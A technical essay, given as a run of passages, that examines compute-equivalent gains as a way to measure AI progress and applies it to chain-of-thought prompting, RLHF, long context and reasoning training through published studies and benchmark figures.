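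CEG also leaves out inference compute, which can change how worthwhile a technique is. With verification, a 6-billion-parameter model outperformed a 175-billion-parameter one that had taken about 26 times as much compute to train. But generating and rating 100 answers multiplied the small model's inference compute by 200. Since the compute needed to run a model rises roughly in proportion to its size, the small model with verification used about seven times as much compute per question as the large model. Running the small model is far cheaper than training the large one for someone who needs a single answer, but the large model could be cheaper overall for a company answering millions of questions.

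AlphaCode, a system for competitive programming, is a more extreme example. A version with 300 million parameters and a million attempts at each problem beat a version with 9 billion parameters and 1,000 attempts. The larger version took about 100 times as much compute to train, so making 1,000 times as many attempts had a CEG of more than 100.

### Minerva

The two ways of estimating C′ can give very different results. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), by Aitor Lewkowycz and colleagues, introduced Minerva, a version of Google's PaLM language model further trained on scientific papers. The researchers preserved the symbols and formatting that give an equation its meaning, which ordinary data cleaning often removes. They also used majority voting, in which the model generates many solutions to a problem and submits the most common answer.

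The 8-billion-parameter Minerva beat the 540-billion-parameter PaLM on MATH, the set of competition problems, and on OCWCourses, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions. Pre-training the larger model took about 67 times as much compute, so the CEG of the fine-tuning was more than 67. On two easier benchmarks, even a 62-billion-parameter Minerva scored slightly below the largest PaLM, so the CEG was below 9.

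Davidson and colleagues then fitted a line to the PaLM models' scores and used it to estimate exact values:

| Benchmark | Fine-tuning, direct comparison | Fine-tuning, fitted line | Fine-tuning and majority voting, fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | over 67x | 1,700x | 1,200,000x |
| OCWCourses | over 67x | 67x | 2,400x |
| GSM8k (school word problems) | under 9x | 5x | 6x |
| MMLU-STEM (multiple-choice science) | under 9x | 5x | 12x |

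The MATH figures are so large because the formula puts the improvement in the exponent, which means that doubling the improvement squares the CEG. If ten times more compute adds 4 points, a technique that adds 12 points has a CEG of 1,000, and one that adds 24 points has a CEG of a million.

The smallest PaLM took about 4 × 10²² FLOP to pre-train. Multiplying that by 1,200,000 gives more than 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, over 1,000 times the highest estimate for GPT-4. It is also at least four orders of magnitude beyond the largest PaLM, the last model in the data. Extrapolating a straight line that far is especially unreliable because benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve. On a hard benchmark, early models are on the flat lower part of the curve, so a line through their scores can greatly overestimate the compute needed for a high score.

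Davidson and colleagues called some of these estimates implausibly high and concluded that the line probably didn't describe how scores rise with compute. Their main table reports the mathematics gains as more than 67x for fine-tuning and more than 2,000x with majority voting. The second figure still depends on the fitted line, since the largest PaLM had only 67 times the compute of the smallest. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), which applies CEG to a later technique, points out that there isn't enough text to pre-train a leading model with many OOMs more compute, so very large CEG values may refer to a model nobody could build.

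### Gains that change with scale

CEG measures how much more training compute an ordinary model would need to match one enhanced by a technique. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that it would be equally valid to measure how much training compute the technique saves at a fixed score. The two definitions give the same number only if the technique is equivalent to multiplying training compute by the same factor at every scale.

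Suppose an ordinary model gains 10 points for every order of magnitude (OOM) of training compute, while a model with the technique gains 15, and both score zero at the same starting level of compute. After two OOMs, the ordinary model scores 20 and the enhanced one scores 30. The ordinary model would need one more OOM to catch up, so the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is 10x. But the enhanced model reached 20 points after 1.33 OOMs, so the technique saves 0.67 OOM, or 4.6x, at that score. After four OOMs, the CEG is 100x and the saving is 22x.

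Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define CEG by compute savings and let it vary with the scale of compute. In their experiments, an LSTM, an older type of network, needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

Davidson and colleagues calculated each CEG at the scale used by the researchers who introduced the technique. These scales ranged from hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of parameters, so the CEG figures are hard to compare. The figures are even less reliable for today's models, because many of these techniques helped larger models more.

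### Flat baselines and selected benchmarks

A large CEG can mean that a technique works very well, or that extra compute barely raises scores on that benchmark. If a technique adds 8 points and a tenfold increase in compute also adds 8, the CEG is 10. If each tenfold increase adds only 1 point, the CEG is 100 million, even though the technique improved the score by the same amount.

Davidson and colleagues estimated the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of LATS on HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that require several facts. LATS scored 71, which was 39 points more than an earlier agent called ReAct. With simple prompts, GPT-4 scored only 15 points more than GPT-3.5, despite having roughly ten times the training compute. The formula therefore gives LATS a CEG of 10^(39/15), or about 400x, although its lower bound on programming was only 10x. The researchers considered the 400x estimate very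 uncertain because the line relating score to compute had only two points. The formula fails completely if the larger model scores lower than the smaller one. On one benchmark where this happened, it gave chain-of-thought prompting a CEG of 0.05, although the prompting raised the larger model's score by more than 10 points.

Poorly trained baselines have a similar effect. PaLM's largest version had too little training data for its size, so it gained less from its extra compute than it should have. This makes the techniques the survey compared with it look more valuable.

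The choice of benchmarks probably pushes the published figures up further. Researchers introducing a technique have a reason to test it on benchmarks where it does well, and to compare it with a larger model when that makes the technique look impressive. Davidson and colleagues also generally kept the highest CEG among the valid comparisons on each benchmark. Their entry for memory retrieval, "over 43x", comes from a dataset of Wikipedia articles. The same technique gained 8x and 17x on a collection of web pages, and almost nothing on two other datasets.

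Some techniques have no CEG. Without a scaffold, a 2023 language model could not operate laboratory equipment or play Minecraft, and more pre-training would not have changed that. C′ does not exist for these tasks, so Davidson and colleagues gave no estimate for many of the scaffolds they reviewed. They suggested comparing one agent design with another, which would measure improvements in scaffolds but not the value of having a scaffold. An average of the survey's figures therefore leaves out some of the clearest examples of unhobbling.

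### Whether one capability scale would help

Davidson and colleagues converted scores into compute because benchmarks have no common unit, and 5 points on one test may be much harder to gain than 5 points on another. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, raises a similar objection to comparisons within one benchmark. A benchmark's designers choose which tasks to include and how to weight them, which can stretch or compress parts of the scale, so 10 points near the bottom may represent a very different amount of progress than 10 near the top.

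This is a serious problem for fitted lines, which assume that each point of score is worth the same factor of compute. It matters much less for direct comparisons, which only require the better model to score higher. Stretching the top half of the MATH scale would change Minerva's 1,700x estimate, but the small Minerva would still beat the largest PaLM, so the lower bound of 67x would not change. A reliable CEG therefore requires an existing baseline model trained at or near C′.

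Even a reliable CEG applies to only one benchmark. A combined scale, such as the one Ho, Denain and colleagues built from 38 benchmarks, could give each technique a single CEG, but the result would depend heavily on their uncertain estimate of how much capability rises with compute.

A combined scale also has to weight different abilities. More pre-training usually improves a model at many tasks, while a calculator improves its arithmetic. Suppose tenfold compute adds 10 points to both an arithmetic test and a reading test, and a calculator adds 20 points to arithmetic and nothing to reading. The calculator's CEG is 100x on arithmetic and 1x on reading. Averaging the two test scores equally gives a CEG of 10x, but giving arithmetic 80% of the weight raises this to 40x, and giving it 20% lowers it to 2.5x.

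None of these averages is more correct than the others. A model with ten times the compute would also have different strengths from the model with the calculator. A CEG can be a meaningful ratio for a particular benchmark, baseline and amount of compute, but no choice of scale makes it a fixed property of the technique.

### Later uses of the measure

Since 2023, researchers have often applied CEG to pre-training methods, where they can train models with and without a change and compare them. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) used CEG to study whether limits on computer chips would stop algorithmic progress. They distinguished methods that help at every scale from those that help mainly at large scale, and excluded techniques that work only when a model is in use.

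In their experiments with small GPT-2-style models, three methods from the first group had a combined CEG of about 3.5x. The methods meant for large scale made the smaller models worse but roughly matched the baseline as model size increased. One of the three methods behind the 3.5x was FlashAttention, which Gundlach and colleagues describe as saving time and energy without reducing the number of operations. Some of the 3.5x may therefore be a saving in time rather than in FLOP.

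Josephson (2025), one of the researchers on the same study, notes in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the team measured CEG by pre-training loss and did not test performance on practical tasks. He calls the 2023 estimates for techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting "potentially dated". He also quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that leading AI companies often find improvements worth about 1.2x compute, sometimes 2x, and occasionally 10x. Most techniques in the 2023 survey had a CEG above 5, but those figures come from benchmarks where the techniques did well, so they shouldn't be read as general multipliers of the kind Amodei meant.

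Gundlach and colleagues also showed that the choice of baseline can determine whether a series of CEGs appears to grow. They considered mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the network for each token, trained with more compute every year. The models' estimated CEG rises by about 63% a year when they are compared with LSTMs, but stays at 2x when they are compared with ordinary transformers. The apparent growth comes from using more compute with a design that scales better than an LSTM.

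Compute-equivalent gains (CEGs) are difficult to convert into a yearly rate for unhobbling. Davidson and colleagues proposed tracking the CEG of the best available techniques over time and comparing its growth with that of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. That would require a fixed baseline, regular tests on the same benchmarks, and models trained specifically for the comparison.

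## Where chain-of-thought prompting and RLHF belong

A compute-equivalent gain (CEG) measures how much a technique helps on a particular benchmark, but not whether the technique counts as algorithmic efficiency or unhobbling. A new network design and a new prompt could both have a CEG of 5. To classify a technique, an analyst has to consider what it changes, what resources it requires, and what else could have produced the same gain.

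### Four tests

Most disagreements about where a technique belongs come from giving different weight to these questions:

1. Loss: for a given amount of pre-training compute, does the technique lower the base model's prediction loss?
2. Weights: does it raise scores while the model's weights, the parameters that training adjusts, stay the same?
3. Cost: does it use pre-training compute, post-training compute or inference compute?
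4. Replacement: could more pre-training produce the same gain?

The loss test matches Aschenbrenner's idea of a within-paradigm improvement, one that produces a better base model. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues also used it to reach their estimate of about 3x a year. The weights test provides the clearest evidence of unhobbling. If a score rises while every weight stays the same, the model either had the ability already or got what it needed from its input. The cost test shows which compute total should include a technique, and the replacement test shows whether the technique has a CEG.

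A network design that reaches the same loss with half the pre-training compute is simple to classify. It passes the loss test but fails the weights test, because a developer has to train a new model to use it. It saves compute only in pre-training, and the old design could reach the same loss with twice the compute. These facts all point to algorithmic efficiency. Chain-of-thought prompting and RLHF are harder to classify.

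### Chain-of-thought prompting

Jason Wei and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting in 2022. They put a few solved problems in the prompt, with the reasoning written out before each answer, and the model then reasoned in a similar way about a new problem. This requires no further training, so the model's weights and loss stay the same, but the model has to generate more text. In the original prompts, the reasoning was up to ten times as long as the answers, so Davidson and colleagues estimated that inference compute rises by up to 10x.

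The CEG of about 9 for chain-of-thought prompting comes from the PaLM models. On two sets of mathematical word problems, the prompting improved the 62-billion-parameter model more than moving up to the 540-billion-parameter one, which took about nine times as much compute to train. On a task of joining letters from different words, the prompting improved performance more than a 67-fold increase in compute did. The gains on most other benchmarks were smaller.

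These savings apply only to training compute. A 62-billion-parameter model running at ten times its normal inference compute uses slightly more compute per question than a 540-billion-parameter model that answers directly.

Because the largest PaLM had too little training data, Davidson and colleagues also estimated the CEG from newer models with 52 and 175 billion parameters, which Anthropic had tested on eight benchmarks. These estimates were much lower, ranging on seven of the benchmarks from 1.2 on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, to 2 on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test. The eighth benchmark, a set of algebra problems called Aqua, gave no meaningful figure because the larger model scored lower than the smaller one.

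Better training of the newer models explains part of the drop. The choice of benchmarks probably explains more, since few of these questions need several steps of calculation. The new estimates are also limited because each line goes through only two model sizes. Still, a CEG of 9 or more seems to apply to multi-step problems and not to questions in general.

At a CEG of 1.5, chain of thought is an inefficient way to improve a heavily used model, because it can raise inference compute by a factor of ten. A developer could get the same improvement by using 1.5 times as much training compute. That would normally mean making the model about 1.2 times as large, which raises inference compute by about the same factor.

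Larger PaLM models usually benefited more from chain-of-thought prompting. In the newer models, the benefit grew noticeably with size only on Aqua. This complicates the idea that a prompt simply unlocks an ability. The same prompt can do nothing for a small model and help a larger one a lot, so pre-training has to build the ability before any prompt can bring it out.

Chain-of-thought prompting is the clearest example of unhobbling, because it raises scores without changing the model. Language models struggle to answer immediately when a problem needs several steps in sequence. Aschenbrenner compares this to making a person answer a hard mathematics problem with the first thing that comes to mind. More pre-training can replace chain of thought on some problems but not on others. On Aqua, more than tripling the model's size did not improve its immediate answers.

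### RLHF

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, the source of Aschenbrenner's evidence for RLHF. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, and fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate such answers, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked the models' answers to about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the fine-tuned model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

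People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had a prompt with examples of following instructions. When both models had 175 billion parameters, people preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time if GPT-3 lacked the prompt and 71% of the time if it had it. The prompt therefore cut the odds in InstructGPT's favour from nearly 6 to 1 to about 2.5 to 1.

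RLHF changes the weights, so strictly it fails the weights test. But GPT-3's improvement with a prompt shows that part of the gain was available without further training. InstructGPT also learned to follow instructions in other languages and to answer questions about code, although its fine-tuning data contained very little of either. GPT-3 could do these tasks too, but needed more careful prompting. When asked what a list in a short program was for, GPT-3 answered about half the time.

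This suggests that RLHF mostly made existing abilities more reliable, which is how Aschenbrenner describes it. The same may not be true of all reinforcement learning. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), a study on mathematics, found that whether reinforcement learning adds new reasoning abilities or sharpens existing ones depends on the rest of the training process.

Davidson and colleagues estimate that the extra training took about 0.31% as much compute as pre-training, so leaving it out of a compute total makes almost no difference. InstructGPT also needs no more inference compute than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

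Estimates of the benefit depend heavily on the test. The survey's CEG of over 3,900 is for human preference. Fine-tuning on the contractors' answers helped more than making the model 30 times larger, and reinforcement learning helped more than making it another 130 times larger. Multiplying the two gives 3,900. But giving GPT-3 a better prompt also helped more than a 130-fold increase in size, which suggests size did little to make people prefer its answers. Davidson and colleagues call the figure overly optimistic, because reinforcement learning had optimised the model for the same human preferences the test measured.

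The survey found no gain on many standard benchmarks. Ouyang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning lowered some scores, including those on reading comprehension, sentence completion and French-to-English translation. They reduced these drops by mixing in more training on predicting ordinary text. InstructGPT then overtook GPT-3 on sentence completion but still trailed it on reading comprehension and translation. These results therefore give no sign that RLHF passes the loss test.

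The survey also gives a CEG above 130 for two summarisation tests and for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model answers truthfully, on the grounds that the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on all three. The TruthfulQA figure is doubtful, because Ouyang and colleagues report that this InstructGPT did slightly worse on that test than a GPT-3 of the same size. If it still beat the large GPT-3, the small GPT-3 must have done so too, and RLHF can't explain the win.

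### GPT-4's exam scores before and after RLHF

OpenAI later compared the base and RLHF models more directly in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), using the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams and exam sections. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that post-training does not substantially change the base model's capability.

Individual scores moved much more than the average. Thirteen rose, by up to 13.4 points (in chemistry), and fifteen fell, by up to 13.3 points (in microeconomics). Chance probably explains much of this variation, because some of the exams are short. The microeconomics exam has 30 multiple-choice questions, so the 13.3-point fall means the base model got only four more right. On a mathematics competition with 25 questions, a 12-point rise came from three more correct answers.

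Both models' prompts also contained solved questions with written explanations, and each model wrote its own explanation before choosing an answer. The base model therefore already benefited from chain-of-thought prompting, and the comparison measures only what RLHF added to that.

OpenAI left free-response questions out of the comparison because its way of collecting those answers probably favours a model that can follow instructions. This was reasonable for a test of knowledge and reasoning, but it removed the questions on which RLHF was most likely to help. Post-training did help GPT-4 a great deal on METR's agent tasks.

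The exam scores are therefore consistent with InstructGPT's popularity. RLHF has a CEG of about 1 when measured on multiple-choice questions with careful prompting, but its CEG can be in the thousands when people rate the answers to ordinary requests.

### Long context

Longer context is hard to classify because it involves both how much text a model can take in and what text a user gives it. The maximum context length rose from about 2,000 tokens in GPT-3 to more than a million in Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

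Raising the limit on text length takes changes to a model's design and training. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, explains that the original transformer could in principle take in text of any length, but beyond a fairly low limit it needed so much memory that the chips could do very little useful computation. A 2019 design reduced the memory needed but made the model somewhat worse, and later designs recovered most of the lost performance. YaRN adapts a model trained mostly on short texts to handle long ones. Byrnes thinks these advances are probably very important but doesn't know how to quantify them.

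Once a model can handle long inputs, giving it more text doesn't change its weights. The extra text also improves text prediction, as Aschenbrenner's evidence showed, so long context passes both the loss test and the weights test. But developers have to design and train the model for long inputs, and the model uses inference compute on every token it reads.

More pre-training could replace some of the text supplied in a model's context, but not all of it. A model could have learned much of a published textbook during pre-training. But Gemini 1.5 Pro learned to translate into Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, from a dictionary and grammar materials in its context. Almost no Kalamang exists online, so more pre-training on web pages wouldn't have helped. It also wouldn't have taught a model what is in a company's private documents.

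An analyst can sensibly divide long context between the two categories. Methods that reduce the compute needed to process long inputs belong under algorithmic efficiency, because they change how developers build and train the model. Filling the context window with useful material belongs under unhobbling. A large gain may need both, but this split at least keeps the analyst from counting the whole gain twice.

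### Whether RLHF counts as efficiency

Byrnes was mainly responding to claims that algorithms become several times more efficient each year, including Epoch AI's loss-based estimate and Dario Amodei's guess of about 4x a year. Byrnes, who has no experience training language models, thinks that improvements to the core learning algorithm have probably increased efficiency by less than 10x since 2018, or about 30% a year, not counting the transformer and the correct choice of training settings.

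Byrnes puts RLHF, reasoning training, tools and the ability to handle images or sound in a separate group of changes that are "not really quantifiable" as efficiency. Byrnes considers them important but not directly relevant to the yearly rates.

A commenter objected that RLHF and similar training can be measured as efficiency. These methods raised benchmark scores far above what people could get by prompting a GPT-3-style base model, so a much smaller model with this training can match a larger one without it.

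Byrnes replied that neither of the disputed rates seemed to include such gains. Epoch AI had measured text prediction, and Amodei's account of "compute multipliers" didn't seem to cover RLHF. The commenter agreed that Amodei had treated reinforcement learning for reasoning separately, as a paradigm change, but thought text prediction was no longer a suitable measure of progress, because developers had shifted their efforts towards reasoning and only pre-training improves prediction.

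The commenter is right that "not really quantifiable" is too strong. A CEG makes exactly this comparison, for a particular benchmark and baseline.

A small model with RLHF matches a large one without it on only some tasks. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) tested whether models could use written feedback to remove offensive words from a sentence. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time, while an InstructGPT with about 1.3 billion parameters succeeded 2.5% of the time. The largest InstructGPT also did worse than GPT-3, succeeding 35.6% of the time.

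*Instruction Induction* (2022) asked models to work out an instruction from a few examples of people following it. InstructGPT models had no significant advantage over GPT-3 models of the same size, except at the largest size. There, on a measure of how closely the model's instruction matched the correct one, InstructGPT scored 15.6 points below people and GPT-3 scored 45.4 points below. As with chain-of-thought prompting, the benefit required a large enough model.

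Byrnes is right that RLHF has no single efficiency multiplier. Its compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is in the thousands when measured by human preference, about 1 on the exams given to GPT-4, and below 1 on benchmarks where InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3. Calculating effective compute requires a single efficiency factor, A, for the whole model, and an average of such different results would be misleading for almost any particular task.

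How to treat RLHF therefore depends on how A is measured. A forecaster who estimates A from prediction loss should leave RLHF out of A and describe its benefits task by task. If A is estimated from benchmark scores of post-trained models, it already includes some of the benefit of RLHF, so the forecaster should not add that benefit again as unhobbling.

The table applies the tests to all three techniques, with a more efficient network design for comparison.

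| Test | Efficient network design | Chain-of-thought prompting | RLHF | Long context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it lower the base model's loss? | Yes | No | No | Yes, if the added text is relevant |
| Does it raise scores with the same weights? | No | Yes, mainly in larger models | No, but a good prompt gives part of the gain | Yes, once the model can handle long inputs |
| Which compute does it use? | Pre-training | Inference, up to 10x more | Post-training, about 0.3% of pre-training compute for InstructGPT | Training and inference |
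| Could more pre-training replace it? | Yes | Partly, with a CEG from 1.2 to over 67 | Hardly at all for human preference; many benchmarks show no gain to replace | Only if the information was available for pre-training |
| Most suitable category | Algorithmic efficiency | Unhobbling | Unhobbling | Efficiency for the longer limit, unhobbling for the text supplied |

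## Where reasoning training belongs

Reasoning training fits every category in the three-way split. It is a new algorithm, it uses training compute, and it may bring out abilities that a base model already has. It also teaches a model to make good use of far more inference compute, which has no category of its own in the split. RLHF was easier to classify because it used little compute and didn't increase the compute needed for each answer.

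OpenAI introduced the first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Companies keep the details of such training secret, but published versions are similar. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) starts from a version in which a model attempts each mathematics problem 16 times, writing out its reasoning each time. A program then checks the final answers. If 4 of the 16 are right, the average reward is 0.25, so each right attempt scores 0.75 above average and each wrong one 0.25 below. Training makes the text of the right attempts more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely.

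If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, each gets the average score, so the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore depends on a model that already succeeds some of the time, which is one reason to call it unhobbling.

### The gain from the first reasoning models

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 how many times more pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. This ratio is the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of o1's reasoning training. They plotted the benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models against pre-training compute and fitted an S-shaped (sigmoid) curve. They then divided the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score by GPT-4o's compute.

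On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, the CEG was about 9x. Ho and Berg repeated the calculation with two sets of competition mathematics problems, MATH level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME, and with other reasoning models, including o3. Most results were between 1x and 100x, with a central estimate of roughly 10x. The reasoning models probably used less than 20% more training compute than the models they came from. On these benchmarks, reasoning training may have been a bigger advance than the transformer.

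The calculation depends on pairing each reasoning model with the model it was built on. Ho and Berg called the pairing of GPT-4o with o3 their most speculative, because OpenAI may have built o3 on the newer GPT-4.1. In that case, a better base model would explain some of the gain. Kourabi and Patel (2026), analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, write that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, which supports the pairing.

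The curve may understate the gain. The newer GPT models used better pre-training methods, and the curve counts the benefit of those methods as an effect of compute, so it underestimates the compute needed to match o1.

Ho and Berg could check their result against only one other company, because most model families had too few data points or no compute estimates. DeepSeek's models had a further problem. DeepSeek had trained V3 partly on the outputs of an early version of R1, its reasoning model, so V3 already had some of the benefit that a comparison with R1 would be meant to measure.

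For Anthropic, the other company, Ho and Berg assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. Users can turn Claude 3.7's "extended thinking" on or off, so the researchers could separate the gain from Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.7 without extended thinking from the gain from turning it on. The total gain was again around 10x, and the two steps contributed about equally. Because the gains multiply, that means about 3.2x each.

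These gains don't extend to everything a model does. Ho and Berg compared reasoning and non-reasoning models on all the benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection and found essentially no improvement on about 10% of them. Reasoning models were barely better at writing fiction or guessing where a photograph was taken. Ho and Berg suspect that reasoning training helps most where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics. Benchmarks consist largely of such tasks, so they probably overstate the benefit for other work.

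### Better training or longer thinking

In October 2025, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord reached a different conclusion from the same Claude data in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*. He plotted Claude 3.7's scores against the logarithm of its average output length in tokens and drew a line through the points. Claude 3.5 was slightly below the line on each of three benchmarks. Ord counted that gap as the benefit of training at equal output length, and the rest of the improvement as the benefit of writing more.

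| Benchmark | Gain at equal output length | Gain from longer output | Share from longer output |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

One reason for the disagreement is that Claude 3.7 writes two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 even with extended thinking off. Ho and Berg mentioned this as a source of uncertainty, but in their even split they attributed all of that first step to training. Ord attributes the extra tokens to inference.

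The choice of unit also contributes, because Ho and Berg divided the gain in equivalent compute and Ord divided it in percentage points. Suppose a model scores 6% on a benchmark, reasoning training raises this to 20%, and longer thinking raises it to 50%. On a typical S-shaped curve, the rise from 6% to 20% takes about as many orders of magnitude of compute as the rise from 20% to 50%. Each step therefore gets about half the credit if the gain is measured in compute, but longer thinking gets 68% of it (30 of the 44 points) if the gain is measured in percentage points.

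The effect reverses higher on the curve. If the scores were 50%, 80% and 94%, the split in compute would still be even, but longer thinking would account for only 14 of the 44 points, or 32%. Claude 3.5 scored close to zero on Mock AIME, so a straight line fit poorly. Ord also tried S-shaped curves on that benchmark, and longer output still accounted for most of the gain.

Ord's comparison at equal output length better isolates the effect of training, so longer thinking probably accounts for more than half of this gain. But the result covers one pair of models from one company. Training and longer thinking also aren't independent, because reasoning training lets Claude 3.7 make good use of chains of thought up to 30 times as long.

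The compute needed for the improvement depends on how much of it comes from reinforcement learning (RL) and how much from longer answers. Ord estimates that RL added only about 1% to the training compute of the first reasoning models. An answer 30 times as long, however, takes about 30 times as much compute every time someone uses the model.

### The returns to more reinforcement learning

Later that month, Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* compared the benefits of increasing RL compute and inference compute. Its main evidence is two charts that OpenAI published with o1. They show the model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rising with each kind of compute. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, but both charts appear to cover a 100-fold increase in compute.

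With 100 times as much inference compute, o1's score rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times as much RL compute, it rose only from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase in inference compute therefore added about 30 points, and each tenfold increase in RL compute about 16. At that rate, raising the score from 20% to 80% would take roughly 10,000 times as much RL compute, compared with 100 times as much inference compute.

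A chart from the launch of o3 fits this estimate: the score rises from about 26% to 88% over four OOMs of RL. Ord also found that o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3, which had roughly ten times as much RL. The rule would predict this, since 3x is about half an OOM.

Ord's figure is consistent with Ho and Berg's CEG of 10x. Their CEG compares models with and without reasoning training, while Ord estimates the effect of increasing a reasoning model's RL budget. The first small amount of RL can be extremely valuable even if later increases bring much less.

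Those increases also added little to total training compute while RL was a tiny part of it. Going from 1% to 10% of pre-training compute raises the total by only about 9%. Once RL equals pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord combined his rule with estimates that 1,000x more inference compute is worth about 100x more training compute, and concluded that a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times more RL compute. Long extrapolations from so few charts are fragile, but they illustrate why he expected that further RL gains would soon require large increases in total training compute.

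Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that most gains from RL come with longer chains of thought, and that inference is often the more efficient kind of compute to increase. It disputes the 10,000x figure because the charts have few points and no numbers on the axes. Training methods have also probably improved since o3. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, scores rose more than twice as fast with compute under one RL method as under another. If OpenAI's line became twice as steep, matching 100x more inference would take 100x more RL instead of 10,000x. But those experiments used much less compute than o1 or o3, so they show only how much the method can matter.

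The reply's other objection is that the cost of reaching any given score falls quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 used about 5 million to do the same. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about 3x in eight months, equivalent to 5x a year. The reply estimates a general decline of very roughly 5–10x a year, although benchmarks may overstate the abilities of the small, cheap models that account for part of it.

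Ord's explanation of Claude 3.7's gain could be correct even if the gain soon stops requiring extra inference compute. In an account of AI progress, a reduction in the inference compute needed for a result is a further kind of efficiency. Algorithmic efficiency doesn't measure this reduction because it is defined by training compute.

*Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of model. The first benefits from extra inference only up to the amount it used per task in training, while the second keeps improving well beyond that amount. Tillman thinks the second kind is more recent and that AI labs are still learning how to produce it. The benefit these newer models get from longer thinking is harder to treat as a fixed result of a given amount of RL.

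### Efficiency and ceilings

A better RL method can make a model learn faster, or it can raise the highest score the model will ever reach. Khatri and colleagues separated these effects by fitting a curve to the share of problems a model solves as RL continues:

R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the compute spent on RL alone, and R₀ is the starting score. R_max is the ceiling, the score the model would approach with unlimited RL compute. C_mid is the compute needed to reach half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. A lower C_mid or a higher B generally means a more efficient recipe.

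Suppose two recipes both start at 20% and have B = 1. The first has a ceiling of 60% and makes half of its total gain in the first 2,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip). The second has a ceiling of 70% but takes 10,000 GPU-hours to get halfway. After 8,000 hours, the first scores 52% and the second 42%. After 100,000 hours, the first scores 59% and the second 65%. Someone who chose between them after a short experiment would therefore pick the worse recipe for a long run.

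The experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. Generating answers and updating the model in a continuous stream, which reduces idle time, mainly improved efficiency. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write longer answers slowed learning at first but raised the ceiling. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and outperformed the small one using a sixth as much RL compute.

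Many of these effects depended on the rest of the training recipe. When Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices and then reversed them one at a time, most versions reached similar performance ceilings and differed mainly in efficiency.

Only some of these improvements behave like the multiplier in effective compute. Halving C_mid has the same effect as doubling RL compute at every point on the curve. No increase in RL compute is equivalent to raising the ceiling, because no amount of RL with the old recipe would reach the highest new scores. More pre-training might reach them, so an improvement can have a finite CEG in pre-training compute but no finite CEG in RL compute.

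Ceilings are also difficult to estimate from short runs. Khatri and colleagues fitted their curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run and correctly predicted the next 50,000. But Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that this curve and a straight line, which has no ceiling, often fit the early part of training almost equally well. When they continued two runs to nearly twice the compute, the straight line was the better predictor for one, and the curve was generally better for the other.

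### Whether the base model already had the ability

If reasoning training only unlocks existing abilities, a base model should be able to solve the same problems as the trained model, given enough attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. They compared open models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and problems with images.

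The models with RL did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics and science benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL version when each had 128 attempts.

RL can raise the average score while reducing the number of problems a model can solve. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After RL, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. Its average success rate rises from 16% to 45%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only A.

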